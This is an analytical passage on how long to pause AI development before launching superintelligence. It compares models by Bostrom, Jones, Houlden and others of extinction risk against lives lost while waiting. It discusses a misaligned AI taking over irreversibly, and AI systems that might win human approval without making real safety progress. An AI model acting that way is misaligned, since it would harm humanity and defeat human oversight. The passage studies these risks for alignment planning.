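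This is the same calculation as Bostrom's launch-or-never threshold, 1 − m1/m0, with discounting added. With Bostrom's death rates in place of Jones's, the acceptable risk is 69 percent. So Bostrom's and Jones's very different attitudes to risk come more from their assumptions about medicine than from their views on utility. Jones assumes AI doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, while Bostrom assumes it multiplies life expectancy by 35.

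In Jones's model, the effect of concern for future generations depends on whether AI lowers the death rate. If it doesn't, lowering the discount rate makes the planner more cautious, and the acceptable risk falls towards zero. If AI halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate makes the planner accept more risk. When future welfare is barely discounted, the acceptable risk in the singularity case rises above 90 percent, even when γ is 3. This is because the planner adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and all later generations would live longer too. Jones gives the example of a world where a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, so a planner who adds up welfare without discounting would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to double lifespans.

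This differs from Binder, where counting future people means waiting for decades, because Jones's model has no option to wait. Future generations would gain just as much from longer lives if the launch came 38 years later at a risk of 1 percent, so a planner who can wait has little reason to accept a risk of 90 percent. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can't be reduced further, and that his calculations apply from then on.

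In Houlden's extension, the economy grows by 2 percent a year even without AI, which weakens the case for running it. In the case where this matters most, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. He then considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent, followed by an AI that brings 30 percent growth. The pause is worthwhile only when the utility curve is relatively flat and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. It can then add up to about 3 percent to the discounted value of the future. In the other cases, it loses up to around 0.4 percent.

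A planner with a more curved utility function gains less from pausing, even though that planner is more averse to extinction. The likely reason is that this planner would run the AI only briefly, and so would benefit from a lower yearly risk for only a few years. A planner who would run it for decades gains a lot from making each year safer.

Houlden also calculates the best pause when the yearly risk falls exponentially, by 10 or 20 percent a year. His original results include a 5-year pause, which lowers the risk to 0.6 percent, a 13-year pause, which lowers it to 0.27 percent, and many cases with no pause. The coding error affected these results, so the no-pause cases are unreliable. The pause lengths are also based on a different harm from delay than the one in Bostrom's model. In Houlden's model, delay is bad because growth arrives later and the planner is impatient, not because people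 die of old age whom AI would have saved.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion than Jones's highest figures imply. They compare scenarios in which a transformative AI takes over most important decisions. In the best one, the AI is aligned with human interests, and the economy grows about as fast as computing hardware improves, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. In the bad ones, the AI is misaligned and humanity goes extinct, either immediately or later, when a hidden danger materialises or the AI gains a new capability. They expect such a takeover to be irreversible, so alignment has to work the first time.

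Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction. If the risk can't be brought to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology at all. They say only unbounded utility can overturn this conclusion, and even then the planner would spend heavily on safety. Jones's figures suggest that a lower death rate could also overturn it, since with bounded utility he gets acceptable risks above 25 percent as soon as AI halves the death rate. Growiec and Prettner's main result concerns how much to spend on safety and whether to build the AI, so it is hard to convert into a number of years.

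The curvature of utility also means that people with different levels of consumption would want to run the AI for different lengths of time. For γ = 2 and a risk of 2 percent a year, Jones's formula implies that someone with average American consumption would not want to run it at all, while someone with half as much would want to run it for about five years. In an article published by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build these systems may tolerate more risk than the average person.

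### What people want besides years

The ethical criticism of Bostrom's paper is largely about what it leaves out. Häggström was shocked that a founder of the literature on humanity's long-term future would consider only people alive today. He accepts that Bostrom states this restriction openly, but thinks the statement works as an escape clause, because it lets Bostrom publish calculations that favour haste and answer objections by saying they merely show what follows from one moral view. Häggström holds researchers responsible for what they choose to study first. Bostrom had planned to include the impersonal analysis but left it for future work, which he says "might never get done".

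Bostrom has not replied to Häggström directly, but he answered similar complaints under the forum version. He said that his earlier papers worked out what follows from the impersonal view alone, and that he considers it healthy for philosophers to examine one position at a time. He added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. A critic replied that caring less about future people is far from being indifferent to extinction, which seems right. Very few people care only about those now alive, and very few weigh all possible future people equally.

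It is possible to calculate what happens in between. Let W be the number of years of their own life that a person would consider equal in value to humanity's long-term survival. Adding the two objectives gives

V(t) = E(t) + W · e^(−ht) · (1 − P(t))

where E(t) is Bostrom's expected years of life, without discounting, and h is 0.1 percent. If W is 140 years, a tenth of the lifespan after a good launch, the reference pause lengthens only from 9.4 years to 10.3. If W is 1,400, so that a person values humanity's survival as much as their own very long life, the pause is about 16 years and the launch comes at a risk of 9 percent. If W is 14,000, the pause is 31 years. A slight concern for the future therefore leaves Bostrom's result almost intact, and a strong one takes the answer most of the way to Binder's 38 years.

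This calculation also helps answer the complaint that the model permits something monstrous. The critic who compared a 97 percent risk of extinction with killing 97 percent of people applied the comparison to Bostrom's later models. In the reference case, the best launch carries an 18.6 percent risk of extinction, which the model treats as equal to killing about 1.5 billion of eight billion people and giving the rest 1,400 years each. The critic argued that anyone who cares about the future at all should find the gamble worse than the killing, since survivors of the killing could rebuild. Bostrom replied that a lottery of deaths gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians mind. That may be a reason to think the killing is worse than it looks, but it is no reason to think the gamble, which is what the model evaluates, is better than it looks. Jones's planner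 also treats a risk of extinction as equal to killing the same share of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would not, which could make the risks he finds acceptable too high.

The objection that life-years leave out much of what people want also applies to their children's happiness and a world they can understand, and some people find the prospect of immortality repellent. Häggström suggests asking an average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects an incredulous refusal even at 1 percent. He may be right, though he has no survey data. If he is, either Bostrom's model assumes far too little risk aversion, or people object to something other than the number of years they could gain, such as other people making the bet for them.

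Several readers also objected that some failures could be worse than death. For example, an AI that obeyed a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Growiec and Prettner count a permanent, drastically worse life for the survivors as an existential risk. Bostrom's formula gives a failed launch a value of zero, but a negative value is easy to add. If failure has a value of minus 1,400 good years, the threshold in the reference case halves to 9.3 percent and the pause lengthens to 16 years. Each further doubling of the gap in value between success and failure adds 6.6 years.

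### Priority for the worst-off

Bostrom's own discussion of fairness points the other way, towards a shorter pause. People with less time left have more to lose by waiting, as putting different life expectancies into the undiscounted formula shows:

| Expected years left without a launch | Best pause |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 months |
| 20 | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 12.7 years |

People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose if a launch fails. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, would therefore launch earlier than the formula suggests. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have a lower average remaining life expectancy than people in rich countries despite being younger on average, so their youth is not a reason for them to want a longer pause.

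The argument depends on what makes someone badly off. If it is having few years left, the old get extra weight and the pause shortens. If it is having lived few years, the weight shifts to the young. Bostrom rejects this second view with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, and there is only one dose of a therapy that would let one of them live to 50. He does not think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it. He prefers to count total lifespan, which generally favours earlier launches in rich countries, though its effect in poor countries is harder to work out.

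Bostrom also considers the view that years after about 70 add little to a life. This would make the best pause significantly longer, because the old would gain less from a launch and the young could lose most of a normal life if it went badly. He thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence for an early launch, because the patients were not offered a trade that put their grandchildren at risk.

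A further problem with the prioritarian argument is that Bostrom identifies the worst-off by how people would fare without superintelligence. After a failed launch, the worst-off are the children, who have had the shortest lives. A prioritarian who looks at final outcomes would give their deaths extra weight and might well wait longer to launch.

Bostrom allows for people who care about one another. A grandmother may want AI to arrive later for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want it to arrive sooner for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this covers only people alive now, which leaves out his own concern for future generations.

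The best launch date depends on a person's age, health and wealth, so no date suits everyone and somebody has to choose. Häggström would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches, and he considers it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent. If people voted only on their own expected years of life, the result would probably be close to the reference case, because about half of humanity has more than 40 years left. Häggström evidently expects a real vote to go against any launch at such a risk.

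## How does the shape of uncertainty about difficulty change the best length?

The planner in the calculations so far knew how risky a launch would be today and how fast research would reduce that risk. A real planner has only a spread of guesses about both. Spreading out the guesses about today's risk does not change the best fixed pause, but spreading out the guesses about the speed of research can change it by decades.

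One rule covers all such cases. Let F(t) be the chance that a launch at time t goes well, averaged over everything the planner considers possible, and let f(t) be the rate per year at which that chance grows. With F(t) in place of 1 − P(t), the slope of Bostrom's expected years of life is zero when

f(t) = m0 · F(t) − m1

The left side is the gain from another year of research. The right side is the loss from another year of deaths, minus a small term, m1, for the benefit of the year people live while they wait. The worked cases below keep the reference lifespans, and the calculations are the author's own.

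### An uncertain starting risk

In his model of safety testing, Bostrom describes a planner who does not know whether the initial risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, with all seven equally likely. Suppose that research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, whatever the initial risk, and that the planner learns nothing in the meantime.

The best pause is 9.4 years, the same as for a planner who is certain that the risk is 50 percent. The seven figures average exactly 50 percent, and expected years of life depend on the risk only through its average. Waiting t years multiplies each figure, and therefore their average, by e^(−rt). A planner who thinks a launch today is equally likely to be perfectly safe or certain to fail should also wait 9.4 years.

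The best pause depends on the average risk, so averaging the best pauses for each risk gives the wrong answer. For the seven risks, those pauses range from zero to 15.9 years and average 7.9 years. Using the median risk can also give the wrong answer. If eight experts put the risk at 10 percent and two put it at 90 percent, the median is 10 percent, at which it is best to launch at once. But the average is 26 percent, at which the best pause is about three years.

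Risk aversion does not make the spread of the uncertainty matter. Bostrom's utility function is curved over years of life, but a launch has only two outcomes, so expected utility is still linear in the probability of disaster.

The result holds only if the planner cannot learn which figure is right before launching, and if research is equally fast whatever the starting risk. The second condition is hard to believe, since whatever makes the risk high today probably also makes it slow to reduce.

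### An uncertain speed of research

Now suppose the initial risk is known to be 50 percent, and the rate of progress r is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5. Research then removes either 1 percent or 39 percent of the remaining risk each year. A planner who used only the average rate, 0.255, would wait 6.9 years and expect a 9 percent risk at launch. But the best pause is 4.2 years, and the risk at launch is 27 percent.

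| Years waited | Risk if research is fast | Risk if research is slow | Average of the two | Risk at the average rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 40% | 39% |
| 2 | 18% | 49% | 34% | 30% |
| 4.2 | 6% | 48% | 27% | 17% |
| 6.9 | 2% | 47% | 24% | 9% |
| 15 | 0.03% | 43% | 22% | 1% |

The last two columns differ because the average of two exponentials falls more slowly than one exponential at the average rate. In the first year the fast case does nearly all the work. Once it has used up most of its risk, what remains of the average is almost entirely the risk from the slow case, which hardly moves. The expected yearly rate of progress drops from 25.5 percent at the start to 6.5 percent after 4.2 years, although the rate is constant in both cases. (Economists meet the same effect when they average over uncertain discount rates.)

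A planner who knew that research was fast would wait 4.8 years. One who knew that it was slow would launch at once, because at that speed waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 69 percent. The best pause under uncertainty is close to 4.8 years, which is long enough to get the gains if research is fast, and the planner then launches even if research has turned out to be slow. A planner who uses the average rate and waits the full 6.9 years does only slightly worse, with 901 expected years of life instead of 924, but makes a more serious mistake in believing that the launch risk is 9 percent when it is 24 percent.

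Milder uncertainty has the same effect. If r is either 0.02 or 0.19, which average to the reference rate of 0.105, the best pause is 6.9 years, with a 29 percent risk, compared with 9.4 years and 19 percent at the reference rate itself.

In this model, the best pause is much shorter if a single underlying difficulty affects both the initial risk and the speed of research than if the two are unrelated. Suppose alignment is either easy, with a 10 percent initial risk and fast research, or hard, with a 90 percent initial risk and slow research. The average risk is still 50 percent and the odds on speed are unchanged, but the best pause falls to 2.2 years and the launch risk rises to 46 percent, because research now works quickly only where there was little to fix.

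Uncertainty about how fast safety research will go shortens the best pause for people alive today but makes it much longer on the impersonal view. On that view, with a background extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year, Binder's formula gives a 19-year pause when r is known to be the average rate and a 101-year pause when r could be either 0.01 or 0.5. As before, progress of 1 percent a year is worth waiting for on the impersonal view but not for people alive today.

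### Work unknown to the nearest order of magnitude

In these examples the planner has at least two definite rates to choose between. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered problems where planners know less in his 2014 essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Giving every child a laptop is hard, but anyone can roughly estimate the cost. Nobody can do that for building a fusion reactor, proving the Goldbach conjecture or describing human values concretely.

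Like the essay on AI timelines and urgency, he treats difficulty as a threshold D, an amount of work that achieves nothing until it is finished. Being ignorant of the order of magnitude means, roughly, that no tenfold range of difficulty seems more than 30 percent likely to contain D. He suggests approximating such beliefs with a distribution that is flat on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest y. The chance of success with z resources is then

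F(z) = ln(z/x)/ln(y/x)

so every doubling of resources adds the same amount. Turning resources into years of research requires assuming a steady level of effort.

If the required pause ranges from 0.1 years (about five weeks) to 1,000 years, with a quarter of the probability in each tenfold step, launching today would certainly fail, and each doubling of the pause adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. This distribution passes the 30 percent test. Putting F into the stopping rule gives a best pause of 9.4 years, which matches the reference case by coincidence, but the chance of a good launch is only 49 percent. Changing the range gives the following results.

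| Work needed | Best pause | Chance the launch goes well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 100 years | 9.2 years | 66% |
| 0.1 to 1,000 years | 9.4 | 49% |
| 0.1 to 10,000 years | 9.5 | 40% |
| 0.1 to 1,000 years, or impossible (50% chance) | 9.8 | 25% |
| 1 to 1,000 years | 15.7 | 40% |
| 5 years of routine work, then 0.1 to 1,000 more | 14.4 | 49% |

A hundredfold change in the hardest case the planner considers possible moves the launch date by about three months. Stretching the upper end of the range shrinks F and f by the same factor, which cancels out of the stopping rule except in the tiny m1 term. Even a 50 percent chance that alignment is impossible adds less than half a year, though the planner expects to fail more often. In the impersonal version, where the best pause is 138 years, the factor cancels exactly, and a tenfold longer tail cuts the chance of success from 79 to 63 percent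 without moving the date.

The easy end of the difficulty range affects the best pause length far more than the hard end does. Raising the minimum time alignment might take from five weeks to a year adds six years to the pause. The best length of a fixed pause therefore depends heavily on whether alignment might take only a few months, and hardly at all on whether it might take ten centuries or a hundred. Most public disagreement is nonetheless about the hard end.

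Cotton-Barratt names two situations in which the flat distribution is misleading. In the first, a task of unknown difficulty also includes a predictable amount of routine work. In the pause model, this work lengthens the best pause by exactly the time it takes, as the last row shows. In the second, the task has a slow but reliable solution, so the probability is concentrated at the top of the range. The upper end then becomes relevant, because there is a date by which the solution is sure to be ready.

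He also says that if work has failed so far and researchers would have recognised a solution, the planner should remove the part of the distribution they have already covered and rescale the rest. With the flat distribution from 0.1 to 1,000 years, researchers who have not succeeded after one year have a 14 percent chance of succeeding in the next year. That chance falls to 2 percent after ten years and 0.4 percent after a hundred. In the reference case, Bostrom's exponential curve implies that researchers without a solution always have a 10 percent chance of finding it in the next year.

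For someone with no sense of the problem's scale, Cotton-Barratt derives a Pareto distribution, in which the yearly chance of success is a constant α divided by the years already spent. He admits that this has odd implications, since a solution could come at any minute and is guaranteed to exist. α has to be estimated by generalising from problems that people have managed to solve. If α is 1 and ten years of research have failed, the best pause is 16 years, with a 62 percent chance of success. If twenty years have failed, the best pause is 21 years, with a 51 percent chance. The more years of research have failed, the longer a pause has to be to make a comparable difference. A flat distribution up to 1,000 years, updated on ten failed years, gives a 25-year pause with a 27 percent chance of success.

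That point also suggests that people who expect AI early have the most reason to want a pause. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that if success grows with the logarithm of effort, an extra unit of work is worth more when less work will be done in total. He asked colleagues how much more safety work there would be in total if human-level AI took 20 to 70 years than if it came within 20. Five answers ranged from 1.4 times to 30 times, with a median of 10. By that median, a month of extra research is worth about ten times as much if AI arrives early. These were quick guesses by people at one institute, but any ratio above 1 would make extra research worth more if AI arrives early.

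### One year or thirty

Flat and exponential distributions both produce one best launch date, with outcomes getting gradually worse on either side, but a distribution with separate lumps doesn't. Suppose alignment takes either 1 year of work or 30, with equal odds, and launching before the work is complete kills everyone.

| Years waited | Still alive at launch | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
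| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 684 |
| 15 | 69% | 50% | 494 |
| 29 | 48% | 50% | 360 |
| 30 | 47% | 0% | 682 |

The two best pauses, one year and 30 years, are nearly tied when the easy case has a probability of 50 percent. At 49 percent the 30-year pause is better (682 expected years against 670), and at 51 percent the one-year pause is better (697 against 682). A planner who knew the probability to the nearest percentage point might therefore still not know which pause to choose. But the choice then hardly matters to the people in the model, because picking the wrong pause at 49 percent loses them 12 expected years out of 682.

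Compromising on the length of a slowdown can be a serious mistake. If one adviser recommends one year and another recommends thirty, choosing fifteen loses 190 expected years. Compared with the one-year slowdown, it adds 14 years of deaths without reducing risk. Waiting 15.5 years, the average amount of work, is just as bad, and stopping shortly before the thirtieth year is worst of all. Political bargaining tends to produce numbers in the middle, so lumpy beliefs are a reason to be wary of it.

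The two nearly tied options also lead to very different outcomes. After one year, almost everyone is alive but there is an even chance of extinction, whereas after thirty, more than half of the original population has died but humanity is safe. They score nearly the same only because the model adds up individual chances of a long life. On the impersonal view, with the same 0.1 percent hazard, a planner would launch after one year only if the easy case were at least 97 percent likely.

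### Published pictures of the distribution

It is hard to tell from what people have published whether their beliefs about the difficulty of alignment are lumpy or smooth. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes optimistic scenarios, in which current techniques are enough; intermediate ones, which need substantial further work; and pessimistic ones, in which alignment is impossible. The company gives no probabilities for the three and hopes that future evidence will show which is true.

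The pause model can be applied to these scenarios even without assigning them probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the intermediate scenario needs ten years of work. Waiting ten years is then better than launching at once if the intermediate scenario is at least about 28 percent as likely as the optimistic one. If it needs thirty years, waiting that long is better only if the intermediate scenario is at least slightly more likely than the optimistic one. The probability of the pessimistic scenario has almost no effect, because no launch date helps if alignment is impossible. In the easy, medium and hard example at the start of the report, waiting ten years is also better, giving 881 expected years of life, compared with 700 for launching now and 430 for waiting fifty years.

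Olah's diagram divides the spectrum more finely, into five labelled levels of difficulty, and illustrates a range of views about where the truth lies. The levels have no units. "As hard as Apollo" could refer to the kind of problem or to the total effort, and one could replace the labels with person-hours and compute a pause only if it means total effort. *How hard a problem is alignment* gives one measure of that effort, estimating that the Apollo programme cost roughly $200 billion in current money. The jumps between the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP look like jumps in order of magnitude, which fit Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic scale better than a scale of years.

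F(t) also has to account for more than difficulty. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has written that he doesn't expect failure if solving alignment only takes training away easily detectable bad behaviour, which he puts at the "trivial/steam engine" level of difficulty. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes this, arguing that developers and governments who don't take extinction seriously can fail at an easy problem. In the model, a fixed chance that developers botch a solution scales down F just as a chance that alignment is impossible does. With the flat distribution from 0.1 to 1,000 years, a 50 percent chance of botching it would lengthen the pause only to 9.8 years. So if the objection is right, it is a much stronger reason for pessimism than for a longer fixed pause, unless the pause itself makes people more careful.

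### Are later months worth less or more?

All these cases raise the question of whether each extra month of a pause is worth less than the month before. If it is, short pauses capture much of the benefit, but otherwise a short pause may be nearly worthless. The philosopher William MacAskill and the former cryptography researcher Wei Dai argued about this in an online discussion of how to make the arrival of advanced AI go well.

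Dai thought some problems other than AI takeover would likely need a pause of several decades. Working out how to treat AI systems may require understanding consciousness, and defending people against AI persuasion may require a better theory of how philosophical arguments work. MacAskill, who favours slowing down and especially pausing at around human level, objected to asking whether a problem is "solved" and preferred to ask how much good each slowdown does in expectation.

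His argument concerned the length of a software-only intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more hardware. He argued that lengthening it has diminishing returns at least as strong as a logarithm. With logarithmic returns, stretching six months to a year is worth as much as stretching ten years to twenty, and it is much easier to achieve. He thought the returns actually diminish even faster, because most research problems behave that way, the total gain has a ceiling, and some of the benefits, such as not catching people by surprise, come from fairly short pauses.

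The first half of this argument holds exactly under the flat distribution. Extending the slowdown from six months to a year adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does extending it from ten years to twenty. The first extension leads to the deaths of about 1 percent of the people alive at the start, and the second to the deaths of 17 percent.

MacAskill's view of research has other support. Cotton-Barratt extended his argument from single problems to whole fields and again expected roughly logarithmic returns. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a case where returns are worse than logarithmic. If the promise of different lines of inquiry ranges over many orders of magnitude, and researchers can tell which are promising, they take the best ones first and their total progress never passes a fixed limit. But the essay points out that assuming such a range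 comes close to assuming the conclusion.

Dai replied that his original point didn't depend on the shape of the curve, and then gave three reasons to think that returns could rise. The first is that several problems may all need solving, and his example can be worked out. Let the chance of solving one problem after x years be

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

so that the chance of failure is 50 percent today and halves every ten years. (This f is a chance of success; the f in the stopping rule is a rate of growth.) If there are four independent problems and every one matters, the chance of overall success is f(x)⁴.

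| Years of pause | One problem | Four problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 5 | 65% | 17% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 40 | 97% | 88% |

With one problem, the first decade adds 25 points and the second adds 12.5. With four, the first adds 25 and the second adds 27. The second derivative shows that the yearly gain with four problems rises for exactly ten years and then falls. The gain from each doubling of the slowdown's length keeps rising for longer, since going from 20 years to 40 adds more than going from 10 to 20. Each doubling of the number of problems extends the period of rising yearly gains by ten years, so with eight problems it would last twenty.

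For people with the reference lifespans, the best pause is 9.6 years with one problem and 26.5 years with four. The pause is longer partly because the starting risk is 94 percent instead of 50 percent. An exponential curve with the same starting risk and halving time would give 18.6 years, so the change in shape accounts for about eight of the seventeen additional years.

Dai is right that returns to a longer pause don't always diminish as fast as MacAskill's logarithm. They can diminish more slowly when alignment requires solving four independent problems, even if the returns on each problem are logarithmic. If each problem has the flat distribution from 0.1 to 1,000 years, doubling the pause from 5 years to 10 adds 3 points to the chance of solving all four, and doubling it from 10 to 20 adds almost 5. The best pause grows from 9.4 years to about 34, with an 84 percent risk at launch. MacAskill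 is right in a weaker sense, because even here the gain per year falls after the first two years.

The main question is whether the problems are independent. Cotton-Barratt noted that when a question splits into parts, one part may account for nearly all of the difficulty. If so, solving the hardest problem matters most, and the curve for four problems moves back towards the curve for one. The same happens if a single advance, such as a trustworthy AI researcher, would help with all the problems. Dai's list of problems, from consciousness to the concentration of power, looks fairly diverse, but nobody has measured how much progress on one would help with the others.

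His other two reasons put a jump late in the curve. During a long pause, cohorts of people with enhanced intelligence could grow up and speed up the work. Humanity might also at some point become wise enough to make a good decision about AI, and the last bit of progress toward that point would have enormous value. Both reasons resemble the case of one year or thirty, in which the years before the jump are wasted unless the pause lasts until it arrives. A generation takes about two decades to mature, and under the model's death rate, 39 percent of the people alive at the start would have died by then. These reasons therefore matter more on the impersonal view than to someone who wants to be alive for the result.

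The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa argued that the quality of a pause matters more than its length. He would rather have one year with a good manager, such as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, than three years with an average head of an AI lab. He argued that AI systems would do most of the safety research during a late pause, so its speed would depend on which systems the manager is willing to trust and how well people understand the findings. He expected good management to make more than a tenfold difference to speed.

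If that estimate is right, the flat distribution supports his preference. One year at ten times the speed gives a 50 percent chance of success and 684 expected years of life, while three years at normal speed give a 37 percent chance and 482 years. A manager who can sustain the higher speed should pause for 6.4 years instead of 9.4 and would launch with a 70 percent chance of success. Pausing for 94 years at normal speed would raise the chance to 74 percent, but fewer than one in ten of the original population would live to see the launch.

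Of the ways Kwa said he could be wrong, the most important seems to be that humans may have to do safety research because its results are hard to verify. Dai raised a similar worry with MacAskill, that where human judgement is the only test, AI systems may find it easier to win approval than to make progress. If either is right, the tenfold speed-up isn't real and the length of the slowdown becomes important again.

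A commenter disagreed with Kwa more fundamentally. If the pause has a fixed length and starts when AI is strong enough to help with alignment, the commenter expected everyone to die as soon as it ends. A three-year pause is then worth three times as much as a one-year pause, because it gives people three more years of life instead of one. The arithmetic is right, but it settles the choice only under extreme pessimism. Counting undiscounted life-years, a one-year pause with more than a 0.14 percent chance of solving alignment is better than a three-year pause with no chance. With a 3 percent discount rate, the chance has to exceed about 6 percent.

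## What if safety research speeds up or slows down during the pause?

In the reference case, research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk in every year of the pause. This assumes that researchers who can study only weaker predecessors of an AI system make progress as quickly as researchers who have the finished system, and that the hardest problems take no longer to solve than the easiest ones. In reality, access to the finished system should speed research up, and running out of easy problems should slow it down.

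The stopping rule can cope with a changing speed if the planner recalculates the launch threshold, P*, whenever the speed changes. The reference lifespans give these thresholds:

| Risk removed per year | Waiting pays while the risk is above |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 18.6% |
| 5% | 31.8% |
| 2% | 53.7% |

If safety research only ever slows down, the threshold rises while the risk falls, so the two cross once. The best time to launch is when they cross.

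### A windfall, then diminishing returns

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build a deployable AGI, and safety researchers work on precursor systems and on theory. The second begins when developers could deploy AGI and lasts as long as they hold it back. He expects a burst of progress at the start of the second phase, which he calls a "safety windfall", because researchers can then probe the real system under controlled conditions and use it in their work. As they use up the most promising ideas, progress becomes merely fast, then moderate, and finally very slow.

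The risk at launch depends on how long research has run at each speed. If r_k is the continuous rate in spell k, and Δt_k(t) is the number of years spent in that spell by time t, then

R(t) = Σ r_k · Δt_k(t)

p(t) = p0 · e^(−R(t))

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is deployable immediately, and research during a pause cuts the remaining risk by 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. The continuous rate for 70 percent is 1.204, so the first 0.3 years add 1.204 × 0.3, or 0.361, to R. The next year adds 0.288. After 1.3 years R is 0.649, and an initial risk of 50 percent has fallen to 50 × e^(−0.649), or 26.1 percent. The table shows the results with the reference lifespans and no discounting.

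| Years paused | Risk removed per year from then on | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 50% | 700 |
| 0.3 | 25% | 35% | 906 |
| 1.3 | 5% | 26% | 1,002 |
| 3 | 5% | 24% | 991 |
| 6.3 | 2% | 20% | 960 |
| 9.4 | 2% | 19% | 905 |

The best pause is 1.3 years, compared with 9.4 in the reference case. The first 0.3 years bring two-thirds of the total gain. The pause ends exactly when research slows from 25 to 5 percent a year, because a risk of 26 percent justifies pausing when research is fast (threshold 7.8 percent) but not when it is moderate (threshold 31.8 percent).

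The best pause is also 1.3 years for any initial risk between about 15 and 61 percent. Because safety research slows down, people who put the risk at 20 percent and at 60 percent would agree on how long to pause. If research instead kept cutting the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, their preferred pauses would differ by more than ten years.

Bostrom's calculations also assume a 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good after launch, and mild risk aversion. In this scenario, they give the same pauses as the simple thresholds at all seven initial risks he considers. Counted from the day AGI is deployable, the best pause is zero at 1 percent risk, 3.6 months at 5 percent, 1.3 years at 20 and 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent and above. He tabulates eight scenarios, which differ in their first phase and in the speed of the moderate spell. In 43 of the 56 combinations of scenario and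 initial risk, the best pause is 1.3 years or less, and it is never longer than 6.3 years.

The limit is 6.3 years because progress becomes very slow at that point. Someone who puts the initial risk at 99 percent would launch then, when the risk is 40 percent, because that is below the threshold for launching when research cuts risk by 2 percent a year. Bostrom also modeled a death rate that falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI is deployable. At an initial risk of 50 percent, this lengthens the best pause in the scenario above from 1.3 years to 6.3, so the pause still ends when research slows.

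These numbers are less reliable than the reasoning behind them. The best pauses cluster at 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years because Bostrom assumed that the speed of safety research changes at those points, and he offers the durations and rates only as illustrations. If the fast spell lasted three years instead of one, the best pause at 50 percent risk would be 3.3 years. If the moderate spell ran at 10 percent a year instead of 5, the best pause would be about 4.5 years (4.1 with his discounting and risk aversion), though stopping at 1.3 years would lose only about 20 expected years of life.

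Diminishing returns in safety research shorten the pause only for people with strong reasons to launch soon. On the impersonal view, with a background extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year, it is worth waiting until the risk from launching falls below 4.7 percent, even if research cuts that risk by only 2 percent a year. In the same scenario, the wait is about 78 years, twice the 38 years it would be if research kept cutting the risk by 10 percent a year. Humanity would then have an 88 percent chance of a good future, compared with 74 percent if the launch came after 1.3 years.

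### Reaching the second phase sooner

If AGI is still some years away, research in the first phase lowers the risk before the pause begins, so the pause can be shorter. With an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of 5 percent a year in the first phase, Bostrom finds that the best pause is 1.3 years if the first phase lasts five or ten years, and 11 months if it lasts twenty.

Bostrom then lets the planner shorten the first phase as well. In one case, the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year during a ten-year first phase. The full first phase lowers the risk to 30 percent, and a 1.3-year pause then lowers it to 16 percent. Someone alive at the start can expect 900 years of life, undiscounted. If the planner could have AGI at once and still pause for 1.3 years, the risk at launch would be 26 percent, but expected life would be 1,002 years. In his table, the best launch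 in this case comes 8.7 years before AGI would have been deployable by default. The best launch comes before that default date in 34 of the 42 combinations that have a first phase to shorten.

Haste is better in this model because the windfall will roughly halve the risk whenever it comes. A year of early research therefore reduces the final risk by only about half as much as it appears to. It removes 5 percent of a risk that was going to fall to 26 percent anyway, while as many people die of ordinary causes as in any other year. Early research at 5 percent a year is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 61 percent. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI capability and then be ready to slow down. He also thinks the first phase is harder to influence, since technical difficulty and competition largely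 determine its length, whereas company leaders or governments might deliberately choose a pause.

The case for hurrying assumes that progress on precursor systems protects the final system in full, because the formula multiplies the reductions from every spell together. It also assumes that the windfall is the same proportional size whether researchers have spent twenty years preparing or none. The second assumption is hard to accept. Researchers must invent tests and oversight methods before they can apply them to a new system in its first few months, and if they do this during the first phase, skipping that phase would shrink the windfall.

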